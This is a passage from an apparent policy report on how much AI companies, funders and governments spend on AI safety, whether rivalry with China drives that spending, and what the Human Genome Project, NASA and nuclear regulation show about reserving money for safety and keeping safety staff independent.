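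Buyers have some reason to want most of this safety research, but much less reason to pay for detecting deception, testing for dangerous capabilities or overseeing systems more capable than their overseers. Of the 17 subjects, the three closest to these had 34, 55 and 164 papers. The total of 253 is 11% of the safety papers and less than 0.5% of all papers since 2019. The true numbers are higher, because safety research often appears in workshops, reports and blog posts instead of at conferences. Still, someone worried mainly about loss of control could reasonably find the 8.3% much less comforting than it looks.

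### Why the number of papers grew

Most of the growth in safety papers came from outside the small group of organisations that specialise in AI safety. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a listed safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available full text had such a link. The number of papers without a link rose from 4 to 804, which accounts for about 85% of the increase.

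The list is incomplete and the search covered only part of each paper, so the search must have missed some links. Even if it missed half of those in 2026, papers from outside the circle would still account for more than two-thirds of the growth.

Rivalry between states might have brought these researchers into the field, but other explanations fit at least as well. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave academics a famous new subject, and companies such as Meta soon released models that a university could download and study on a modest budget. A doctoral student can find a way around a chatbot's safeguards without training a model. Grants, jobs at AI companies, and public warnings about AI risk may also have drawn them in.

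The timing slightly favours these explanations. Safety's share rose most between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.2%. Researchers submitted the 2024 papers between September 2023 and May 2024, about a year after ChatGPT appeared. The strongest American race rhetoric came later, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. But the United States had already imposed broad controls on chip exports to China in October 2022, so rivalry could still have contributed.

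Secrecy could also have raised safety's share of published papers. If companies stop publishing their best capabilities work but continue to publish safety research, that share rises even though nobody has changed what they work on. This probably affects the companies' own publications more than the conferences as a whole, where most authors are academics.

### What companies publish

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke counted the research that three leading companies put on their websites. The sample was 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025, and 233 Google DeepMind papers from 2023 onwards. A language model estimated from each title how likely the work was to be about safety. The share of safety research rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind, and fell steadily at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the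 three.

Readers quickly found problems with the comparison. Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate alignment site that Finke had not counted. DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work that has little to do with language models, which makes safety look like a smaller part of its research. More fundamentally, none of the companies publishes most of its work on making language models more capable. Finke readily accepted that the sample was flawed, and had warned from the start that publications might have little to do with how the companies actually divide their effort.

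The fall at Anthropic is therefore weak evidence that it has cut back on safety. Its product teams may simply have started writing more posts. Other public signs of safety activity are also weak evidence. Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, but a company can write a framework without spending much to carry it out.

### What companies spend

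Computing power is a better measure than publications because it is one of the largest costs of AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing power, which it called "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July, and that research led by AI itself used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimates cover a single week, and one large training run could change them. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety. It says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*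 that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, which would make them more trustworthy.

The 6% covers neither computing power for customers nor salaries. The research group Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing power for research, $2.7 billion on running models for customers and $2.9 billion on staff in 2025. These add up to all of its $9.7 billion in expenses, so the staff figure may include other costs. The estimates don't separate safety spending from other spending.

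Suppose that safety also took 6% of research computing power in 2025. That would have cost about $246 million, which gives three different shares:

| Compared with | Total | Safety computing as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Research computing power | $4.1 billion | 6% |
| All computing power | $6.8 billion | 3.6% |
| All expenses | $9.7 billion | 2.5% |

Including safety researchers' pay could change the estimate even more. If a fifth of staff costs went to safety, safety spending would rise by $580 million, to 8.5% of all expenses. Some safety research needs many people and few chips, so the share of computing power a company uses for safety may understate its effort. Without staff figures, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic spent closer to 3% or 9% of its money on safety.

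Safety's share of a company's computing power can also fall without any cut to safety research. Suppose a company uses 45 units of computing power for capability research, 5 for safety research and 50 to serve customers. If customer use grows to 150 units while both kinds of research stay the same, safety's share falls from 5% to 2.5%.

It also matters where extra computing power for safety comes from. The company in this example could double safety to 10 units by taking 5 from customers or 5 from capability research. Safety's share of all computing power would be 10% either way. In the model in Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, taking the units from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged, while taking them from research delays those capabilities and gives safety researchers more time.

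The amount Anthropic spends on safety has almost certainly risen since 2023, even if its share of total spending has fallen. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. If safety took half of that spending in 2023 and only 3% now, safety spending would still have risen from about $217 million to $1.2 billion a year. Spending on everything else would have grown much faster, from about $217 million to nearly $39 billion.

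OpenAI's accounts are even less informative about safety spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, with about 10% going to the final training runs for models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and basic research. The estimate doesn't separate out safety work, which could be in any part of the total.

In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. At that rate, monitoring takes a sixth of the new total (20 units out of 120). That is far more than Anthropic's 6%, but the two figures measure different things. Monitoring watches the models a company already has, and researchers may learn little from it about how to align future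 ones. Still, the figure shows that a leading company will accept a large increase in computing costs for safety even when it has many competitors.

### Grants and public budgets

Private donors have paid for much of the specialist work on AI safety. The conference papers credit Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, 120 times. They credit the next two philanthropic funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute, only 10 and 8 times. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy invited researchers to apply for $40 million in technical safety grants. The foundation funds this work because it worries about global catastrophes, so rivalry between states explains little of this funding.

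Governments have budgeted for AI safety in such different ways that their figures do not add up to a meaningful total:

- **United Kingdom.** In 2023 the government announced an initial £100 million for a taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. In 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research with several partners.
- **United States.** For 2024 Congress provided up to $10 million for a new AI Safety Institute. Military research such as DARPA's AI Forge has separate funding.
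- **European Union.** In 2025 the European Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for help with assessing dangerous models under its AI Act.
- **China.** Its counterpart to the British and American institutes, launched in 2025, is a network of existing universities and research centres, so its work is spread across their budgets.

The British and American cases suggest that rivalry can both increase safety funding and redirect it. The British government originally presented its taskforce as a way to build the country's own AI capability as well as to make AI safe. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it tasks that include assessing foreign AI systems. A safety budget may survive because officials want to know what a rival's models can do, while safety work on the country's own models gets less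 attention.

### Why the popular ratios mislead

People often cite the ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending to show how neglected AI safety is. *Safety Spending at Scale*, a web page, estimates that the world spends $700 million to $1.25 billion a year on safety and more than $100 billion on capabilities, a ratio of "roughly 100:1 to 150:1". Neither amount has a clear primary source, and dividing $100 billion by the safety estimates gives a slightly different range, about 80:1 to 143:1.

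Updating only the larger number raises the ratio sharply. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make $720–740 billion in capital investments in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Dividing this by the same safety estimates gives a ratio of between about 580 and 1,060 to 1. Within Anthropic's research computing, the ratio of other work to safety is about 16 to 1.

| Safety compared with | Capability or other spending per unit of safety |
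|---|---|
| The rest of Anthropic's research computing, July 2026 | about 16 |
| The web page's estimate of capability investment | 80–143 |
| Four companies' capital spending, 2026 | about 580–1,060 |

The last two rows are unusable as evidence because nobody can check the safety figure they share. Capital spending is also a poor measure of work on capabilities. Much of it pays for data centres that will serve customers for years, and Amazon's includes warehouses. Epoch AI argues that most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI. The Anthropic ratio is far more useful because it compares two uses of the same resource at the same company, though it covers only one week.

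None of these ratios shows whether safety spending is adequate, which depends on how much the remaining problems cost to solve.

### The case that rivalry drives AI spending

Governments describe AI as a contest between states. In 2017 China announced its aim to be a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending. The Pentagon's annual AI funding request then grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

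Private investors have followed governments in putting more money into defence. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, reports that defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion in venture capital in the first ten months of 2025, more than twice as much as in all of 2024. Europe now has 13 specialist defence-technology funds, at least five of them founded in 2025. Many investors expect governments to keep buying. Bego considers Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine a major cause of the boom. Much of it therefore reflects rivalry between states, though not between the United States and China.

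Leading AI companies, including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had signed deals with the Pentagon by 2025. That December, the Pentagon launched a platform to give its 3 million staff access to several companies' models. Many other governments want "sovereign" AI that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers, even if it costs more or works less well.

These sums are large for a military programme but small next to commercial investment. The four companies in Fitzgerald's count spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, or about $2.3 billion a day. The Pentagon's AI request for 2024 was less than one day of that spending. Its contracts with large technology companies from 2018 to 2022, which Bego puts at $53 billion, were worth less than a month of it. Even if the Pentagon's AI budget has grown tenfold since 2024, it would equal about 2.5% of what the four companies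 plan to invest this year.

Customer demand is a much better explanation for most of the money. Alphabet and Microsoft reported strong cloud growth in October, as AI demand surged and they spent more on infrastructure (Miller, 2026, *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*). Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, drew much the same conclusion from those results and Amazon's. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion that month because suppliers delivered late.

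American companies also spend far more than at least some of their Chinese competitors. According to Epoch AI, Z.ai spent $183 million on research computing in the first half of 2025, and MiniMax spent $142 million in the first nine months. Anthropic's $4.1 billion was more than seven times what the two would spend together in a year at those rates. Larger Chinese companies such as Alibaba spend more, but Anthropic could have stayed ahead of Z.ai and MiniMax for much less. Its budget makes more sense as an attempt to keep up with OpenAI and Google.

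Rivalry could still matter more than government contracts suggest, because some of its effects wouldn't appear in defence budgets. Bego argues that if investors lose confidence in AI, governments may feel pressure to support the market for strategic reasons. Companies that expect to be rescued can take bigger risks. Fear of China can also make investment cheaper, for example by leading officials to approve data centres faster.

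### The case that companies use the race

A company can invoke China to win policies it would want anyway. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned the US Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. Transformer, which collected these examples, counts more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission on the Trump administration's AI strategy. OpenAI cited the race with China to argue for faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules.

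Companies draw opposite conclusions from the race with China, and each company's view of how to win fits its business interests. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world, and has called export controls misguided. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and needs a lot of chips itself, wants tighter controls. That doesn't prove either company is insincere, and Transformer accepts that some people who make the argument about beating China have legitimate concerns.

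Opponents of safety rules have used the argument too. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a campaign website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Rivalry threatened safety here without moving any money, because opponents used it against a shared testing requirement. Companies could have met that requirement without falling behind domestic competitors subject to the same law.

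Transformer also argues that China is not racing in the way Americans imagine. The AI+ Initiative, its main national AI plan, doesn't mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into a single project. China's latest five-year plan does promise to explore ways of developing general AI, and several Chinese company heads say they want to build it, so the difference is partly one of emphasis. (Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, which has also funded think tanks that influenced American policy on China.)

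Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, add that an AI race has no finish line and that leads do not last. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. It kept the method secret, but competitors could see from the release that the approach worked. DeepSeek had a similar model four months later. Arbel and Tokson admit that some technologies spread slowly. Western countries have kept their lead in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines for decades, because copying these takes factories and practical know-how as well as ideas.

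These arguments are better at addressing whether the United States should race than at explaining why it spends so much. A government that wrongly believes it is in a race may still spend as if it were in one. Arbel and Tokson themselves warn that the belief could come true, because each country's investment looks threatening to the other and gives it a reason to invest more.

Competition with China may put real pressure on safety spending, or it may be a "convenient alibi" for cutting it. A company under real pressure cuts safety work because it fears losing to China, and might restore it if the rivalry eased. A company using China as an alibi would have made the cut anyway, so a treaty with China would affect how it explains the cut more than how much it spends on safety.

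### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Spending totals can't show which of these accounts is right, because both predict that companies will invest heavily and talk about China. The accounts differ in what they predict will happen when one factor changes and the others stay the same.

| What to look at | If rivalry with China drives spending | If companies mainly use it as an argument |
|---|---|---|
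| Reaction to a breakthrough | American companies invest more after a Chinese breakthrough than after an equally impressive American one | They react to any competitor that might take their customers |
| Internal budget papers | China appears among the reasons for large projects | China appears mostly in lobbying documents |
| Policies that would cost the company money | It supports some of them to hold China back | It mentions China only when the policy helps it |
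| A lasting fall in tension | Investment slows even if sales keep growing | Investment continues to follow sales |

The comparison of breakthroughs matters because DeepSeek is a commercial competitor as well as a Chinese one. If American companies spent more after DeepSeek released R1, that alone would not show whether they feared losing customers or losing to China.

The conference papers could provide a similar test for safety research. Many authors thank their funders at the end of a paper, so searching the 2,328 safety papers for military and other national-security agencies would show how many had such support. If rivalry has driven much of the growth, that number should have risen faster than the total, particularly after 2022. The search would miss people who entered the field because of the race but had other funding.

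Comparing companies in different countries would also help test whether rivalry is the main cause of poor safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. Mistral, which is furthest from the contest between the United States and China, came last. This is mild evidence against rivalry as the main cause. However, Mistral also has less money than the leading American companies, and the grades measure practices and transparency rather than spending.

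The most useful data would be a regular record of how each company divides its computing power, covering the periods before and after a shock. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job on their chips, including its purpose, who ran it and the hours it used, and publish the totals. They think thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. That might be accurate enough to catch a company secretly doing a lot of capability research. But if the 6% means percentage points, the error would be as large as the whole share that Anthropic says it spends on safety.

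## Reserving money for safety and making its spenders independent

A government that wants to protect safety work can reserve part of a budget for it, or give the money to people who don't answer to the project they are checking. The Human Genome Project reliably funded ethics research with reserved money, but the researchers had little power over what anyone did with their results. NASA set up a separate safety office after *Challenger* but left most of the money with the programmes it was checking. Both designs are useful, but neither does much to slow a race.

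### Five percent for ethics

A set-aside is a fixed share of a budget reserved for a named purpose. One of the best-known examples in research is from the Human Genome Project, the public effort to read all of human DNA, which ran from 1990 to 2003. In 1988 James Watson, who led the work at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced that some of the money would go to studying the project's ethical, legal and social implications. NIH set aside 5% of its genome budget, and Congress made that a legal minimum in 1993. The Department of Energy, the project's other American funder, reserved about 3%.

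NIH's 5% set-aside for ethics research stayed in force during a race. In 1998 the company Celera announced that it would sequence the human genome faster than the public project, which then set itself earlier deadlines. NIH still had to reserve at least $5 million for ethics research out of every extra $100 million it received for the genome.

The grants paid for studies of how patients react to genetic tests, what scientists should tell the people whose DNA they study, and whether insurers and employers discriminate on genetic grounds. The work on discrimination informed a 2008 law that covers health insurance and employment but not life insurance. It is unclear how much the research sped up the law's passage, because members of Congress had been introducing similar bills since the mid-1990s.

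Critics complained that the programme had no reliable way to turn research into policy. Its advisory group tried to provide one, but the group's chair, the lawyer Lori Andrews, resigned in 1996 after disputes over its budget and independence. Andrews later quoted Watson as saying he had wanted a group that would talk and never get anything done. Watson may have been joking, but the programme did depend on the institute whose science it studied.

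The genome programme is only a partial precedent for AI safety. Its researchers studied how people would use a technology and did not have to make a dangerous machine safe. The rule was also easy to follow, because giving up 5% of the budget barely slowed the sequencing.

### The call for a third of AI research budgets

In May 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 24 co-authors proposed a much larger share for AI in the journal *Science*. They called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They wanted funding for this work to be comparable to funding for capabilities, but did not calculate how much it would cost to solve the open problems.

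No leading AI company has announced that it will meet the target, and no major government requires it. At Anthropic, a third of the estimated spending on research computing in 2025 would have been nearly $1.4 billion. That is more than five times what the company would have spent at the 6% share it reported for one week in July 2026. (The proposal also covers ethics and spending other than computing, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable.)

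In 2023, as Gan notes, OpenAI had made a more specific promise to devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI. Fortune reported the next year that the team responsible had never received that much and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI closed the team less than a year after making the promise.

Even if OpenAI had kept its pledge, safety's share of its computing power would have shrunk, because the pledge did not cover computing power acquired later. If a company with 100 units promises 20 of them to safety and then doubles its total every year, after three years it has 800 units, and the promised 20 are only 2.5% of them. A set-aside has to apply to each year's budget to maintain safety's share during a race.

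### A 25% safety share for every company

Gan's model of three racing companies shows what might happen if all three had to reserve computing power for safety and did so. Gan raises safety's share at each company from the original 5%. In the last column, a common rule also sets the amount of capability research.

| Safety share | Capability research when racing | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance of catastrophe under a common rule |
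|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

In Gan's model, giving safety five times as much computing power reduces the risk substantially but makes safety research only about 1.6 times as fast. Gan assumes that half of all learning about safety needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of computing power, so learning speeds up by a factor of 0.5 + 0.5 × √5.

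The companies also respond by racing faster, because a month's delay now prevents less harm. Gan's formulas imply that a 25% safety share would have cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 46% if the companies had kept capability research at 50%. The faster race cancels about 8 of those 29 percentage points. Similarly, if safety research instead becomes 25% more productive, the risk falls from 75% to 63% at the original speed, but only to 66% once the companies speed up.

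The response is probably exaggerated. With 25% of computing power going to safety and 75% to capability research, nothing is left for customers. The companies in the model accept this because they earn nothing from customers during the race. A real company needs revenue, so it would probably have to take some of the computing power from capability research, which would slow that research.

Most of the drop in risk from 75% to 4.1% comes from the limit on capability research. With that limit in place, raising safety's share from 5% to 25% reduces the risk by only another 1.7 percentage points. In this model, reserving money for safety is a poor substitute for limiting capability research, though it is useful when added to the limit.

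### Which computing power to give up

Gan's companion paper asks whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research. It describes a regulator who wants to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible without costing customers too much or delaying new capabilities for too long. The main inputs are:

| Input | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Starting use of computing power | 50% capability research, 5% safety, 45% customers |
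| Length of takeoff at full speed | 18 months |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75%, or 25% in a lower-risk version |
| The same chance after a 12-month pause at the start | 40%, or 10% in the lower-risk version |
| Growth of computing power | Doubles every six months |
| Speed of research and quality of service | Both ten times higher by the end |
| Value of computing power to customers | Grows with its square root |
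| Most that customers may lose | 11.5% of the value of their services during takeoff |
| Longest delay to any capability | 12 months |
| Discount rate | 3% a year |

The 40% and the 12-month limit come from the same AI Futures Project example as the 18 months and the 75%. The limit is roughly how long a rival would need to catch up. Gan chose most of the other figures.

Taking computing power from customers makes AI safer as long as the extra safety research teaches people something. With Gan's numbers, customers' share of computing power can fall from 45% to about 35%, while safety's share rises to almost 15%. Customers lose 22% of their computing power but only 11.5% of its value, because they give up the least valuable uses first. If the company also does more of its safety work early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the lower-risk version.

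Early safety work is worth more because it protects against all later dangers. Customers also give up less early on because computing power is scarcer and models are worse. Gan finds that this argument could fail if safety research became more than about three times as productive during takeoff.

Taking computing power from capability research also slows development, which gives researchers more time to learn but prolongs exposure to existing models. With Gan's numbers, the extra time matters more than the longer exposure, and taking a unit of computing power from capability research reduces the danger by 25% more than taking it from customers. If safety research were less than about 16% as productive as Gan assumes, taking the unit from customers would reduce the danger more.

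Slowing capability research also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the computing power that research will release when takeoff ends. Gan finds that customers should pay for safety if they could use more than 63.5% of all computing power after takeoff. If they could use less, they would gain less from an early end to takeoff, so some of the money should also come from capability research.

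The answer also changes if the regulator is willing to make customers lose 34.5% of the value of their services instead of 11.5%. Capability research is then the better source, however much computing power they could use later. It is also the better source if research already takes more than about 64% of computing power. Gan cites one leading company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of computing costs went on something other than paying customers. Not all of that was capability research, but the figure suggests that real companies may be closer to the point where research is the better source.

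Gan finds that a regulator usually loses little by committing to a fixed safety share before knowing how well safety research works. The exception is when safety work also advances capability. Gan also assumes that the regulator can see what each company uses its chips for.

A set-aside that takes computing power from capability research therefore also slows that research, so companies that fear falling behind will resist it much more than a set-aside that customers pay for.

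### Who paid NASA's safety staff

After the *Challenger* accident, the Rogers Commission recommended a safety office that reported to the head of NASA, had direct authority across the agency and was independent of the programmes it checked. NASA created the office in July 1986. *Space Shuttle Accident* (1987), a review by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, found that NASA had addressed or was addressing the intent of all 39 recommendations in the commission's report.

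The auditors were less satisfied with who controlled the money. GAO's *Space Program Safety* (1990) reports that the safety offices at NASA's field centres had about $124 million for the year. More than 90% of it came from the projects they were checking or from the headquarters offices that supervised those projects. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, the new headquarters safety office supplied only $1.1 million of the $13.4 million, and earmarked it for specific tasks.

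GAO found no evidence that this arrangement had made safety work less effective, but officials at the Johnson Space Center said the Space Station project had significantly underfunded safety work and then refused to provide more money. Johnson's safety director warned that "he who controls the funds also determines the content of the activity".

NASA refused to move the money to the headquarters safety office. It argued that if another office paid for safety, project managers would feel less responsible for it and have less contact with safety staff when setting priorities. The concern is reasonable, and safety managers at the Goddard Space Flight Center said project funding had caused them no problems. The auditors replied that project managers should keep paying for safety work on their own hardware but should not control the budget of the people who check it.

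For a while, the reforms seemed to work anyway. In 1995 another booster joint developed a problem, and NASA kept senior managers informed and held weekly press meetings about it. GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1996) concluded that information about risks was flowing much more freely than before *Challenger*. But some managers worried about the future, because NASA had to cut another $2.5 billion from Shuttle budgets by 2000 and planned to hand Shuttle operations to a single contractor.

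The handover eliminated tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). The source of funding for safety staff hardly changed. An inspector general's report published by SpaceNews (2001) shows that the parts of the Shuttle programme responsible for the orbiter, fuel tank and engines were still paying for Johnson's Shuttle safety division, which had 22 civil servants and 120 contractors.

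In February 2003 *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth because foam had damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the head of the safety office created in 1986 had never had direct authority over safety work at the centres. Programmes still "bought" safety services from the people meant to check them, and a programme with less money could buy less. One official at Johnson advised the Shuttle's manager on safety and then reviewed the same work for headquarters. Elsewhere, the Board found one person filling at least three safety posts.

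This dependence predated the Shuttle. The human spaceflight programme had paid for NASA's first reliability office, which disappeared by 1963. The safety offices that Congress demanded after the Apollo fire also relied on the programmes they oversaw. Apollo had plenty of money, so its managers had less reason to economise on safety staff. Financial independence probably matters most when a programme is short of money.

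### The independent technical authority

The Columbia board proposed taking some decisions away from programme managers and giving them to an independent technical authority, which would set the Shuttle's technical requirements and rule on any request to waive them. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. Under this arrangement, the booster project's manager could not have waived his own launch constraint before *Challenger*.

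The board's models included the US Navy's nuclear reactor and submarine safety programmes, which separate technical decisions from managing costs and schedules. It also pointed to the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently checks Air Force launches. Those launches failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. The two groups flew different rockets and payloads, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the checks.

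The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also wanted a detailed plan for the authority before the Shuttle flew again, followed by annual reports to Congress. NASA (2004) announced that a new Engineering and Safety Center was already doing independent tests and reviews. Government Executive's *Management Makeover* (2005) reports that NASA had also designated an independently funded authority to enforce technical requirements and verify that launches were ready.

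NASA soon changed how this authority worked, but kept the separate funding. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, the agency's head delegates authority to the chief engineer, the head of safety and the chief medical officer, who delegate it to people at the field centres. None of them depends on a programme for funding. NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) records that a senior council reviewed and kept the arrangement, but asked for a minimum list of posts that needed independent funding.

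The Shuttle flew 22 more times after *Columbia* without losing a crew. It had also flown 24 times without losing one before *Challenger*, so the record is weak evidence that the reform made flights safer. The case better supports the claim that independent funding can last, because NASA still had it 15 years after *Columbia*, though the 2018 request shows that officials were looking at how much of it they needed.

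### Promoting and regulating nuclear power

The US Atomic Energy Commission had a deeper conflict of interest, because from 1954 it both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. In the late 1960s and early 1970s Milton Shaw, who ran its reactor development division, controlled the money for both safety research and new reactors. Shaw regarded ordinary water-cooled reactors as a mature technology and gave priority to the breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses. The commission's regulatory staff wanted more research on the reactors companies were already building, but did not control the budget.

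One of their main questions was whether emergency cooling water would reach a reactor's core after a pipe broke. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, much of the water escaped before it could cool the simulated core. The commission had planned a larger reactor to study this kind of accident since the early 1960s, but the reactor's first nuclear test took place only in December 1978. By then, American companies were running dozens of commercial reactors. Technical problems and redesigns contributed to the delay, along with funding priorities.

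Public hearings in 1972 and 1973 revealed that many of the commission's own researchers doubted its assurances about emergency cooling. In 1973 its new chair, Dixy Lee Ray, moved safety research out of Shaw's division, and Shaw resigned. In 1974 Congress voted to abolish the commission. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation and received its own research office, while the development of nuclear power went to another agency.

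The separation gave regulators control of their research but did not guarantee its funding. Their research budget grew to around $200 million a year by the early 1980s, helped by public alarm over the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, then fell by roughly half by the end of the decade. Utilities had stopped ordering new reactors and the accident was fading from memory, but dozens of existing reactors still needed safety research.

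### How the two designs fail

Set-asides are especially vulnerable to relabelling, because a manager can meet the target by calling existing work safety work. The safety label can be broad. NASA planned to spend more than $500 million on safety-related work in 1990, but only about a quarter of that was for the centre offices that did the checking. Most of the rest was to pay contractors to control the quality and safety of their own products. An AI company could similarly count reinforcement learning from human feedback as safety spending, even though it would pay for that work anyway. If an independent body awards the money, managers can't choose the label, though researchers will still describe their proposals in whatever terms help them win grants.

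A shortage of qualified researchers affects both designs. A company could move a third of its chips to safety research within weeks, but it couldn't train five times as many safety researchers that quickly. The genome programme's funding for bioethics helped to create a field, but this took many years. Gan argues for spending early, which is harder to do because experienced people are scarcest in the first year. A gradual increase would waste less money, provided that the final share and the date for reaching it are fixed in advance.

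Capture by the funder is more dangerous than it looks, because a funder can pay for a different study instead of suppressing a finding, as Shaw did by favouring breeder reactors. Independent funding protects against this much better than reserving a percentage of the budget does, since a company that gives a third of its budget to safety can still choose which questions to study. But an independent office also needs access to the work and the power to act on what it finds. Congress's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had considerable independence, but it could not stop a launch.

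The same problem could arise under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. As Gan describes it, each company is to have an internal safety team, an external auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results. If a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor depends on the company, much as NASA's safety staff depended on the Shuttle programme, and has a reason to avoid upsetting it. The auditor would be more independent if a public body assigned and paid it.

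Neither design can easily prevent cuts after a rivalry fades. Reserving a percentage of the budget for safety stops managers from cutting safety faster than everything else, as NASA did between 1970 and 1986, but safety funding still shrinks with the total. In the 1990s, NASA tried to build robotic spacecraft "faster, better, cheaper", with less emphasis on reliability. Jones reports that nine of the first ten missions succeeded, but four of the five in 1999 failed. The early successes could easily have made the cuts look harmless.

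When a budget falls after a race, a guaranteed minimum would protect safety research better than a percentage. Suppose a technology's budget rises from 100 to 400 units during a race and falls to 150 afterwards. A 10% set-aside gives safety 40 units at the peak but only 15 later, while the dangerous machines built during the race are still in use. A rule that safety gets 10% of the budget or 30 units, whichever is larger, would provide 30 units after the race and keep more of the researchers employed, though a later legislature could repeal it.

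### Public AI safety institutes

The British AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation have one important kind of independence, because the companies whose models they test don't control their budgets. But each belongs to a government department that also promotes the country's AI industry. This conflict is milder than the Atomic Energy Commission's because neither institute licenses AI models. If a government gave its institute the power to block a release, the case for moving it out of the department would be much stronger.

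The institutes also depend on companies for early access to models. A company that dislikes an institute's findings could offer less access next time, so it can influence the institute much as a funder can. A legal right to test the most capable models would reduce that influence. The institutes would also need to publish their main findings, or at least send them to someone outside the department, so that officials could not quietly ignore an awkward result during a race.

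Annual public budgets leave the institutes exposed to changes in political priorities. One alternative is to charge the companies being regulated, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does. Since the early 1990s, fees from those companies have covered most of its budget, though Congress still sets the size of that budget. A similar fee on AI companies could rise with the computing power they use for research, so that safety funding would grow during a race. The companies would have a reason to lobby for a smaller institute, as any industry that pays for its own regulator does, but a company that failed a test could not cut the institute's funding on its own.

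## Lowering the reward for speed

A developer that reserves money for safety still has the same reasons to hurry. Some policies try to change those reasons by reducing the reward for finishing first, making a developer bear more of the danger its speed creates for others (the hazard externality), or making safety cheaper. In formal models, limits that bind every competitor work far better than one developer's restraint. Audits can reduce risk but do little to slow a race. Rival states can agree to slow down together, but only while each could still respond in time if the other cheated.

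| Design | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Dearer or cheaper computing power | The cost of both safety and speed |
| Payment for verified safety results | The cost of safety |
| Purchasing conditions | The prize |
| Liability and insurance | The hazard externality |
| Sharing the winner's gains | The prize |
| Immediate publication of capability findings | The prize and the hazard externality |
| Audits | How much safety work developers do, and how well |
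| A common limit on speed | The prize and the hazard externality |
| Safety research shared between rivals | The cost of safety |

### Computing prices and subsidies

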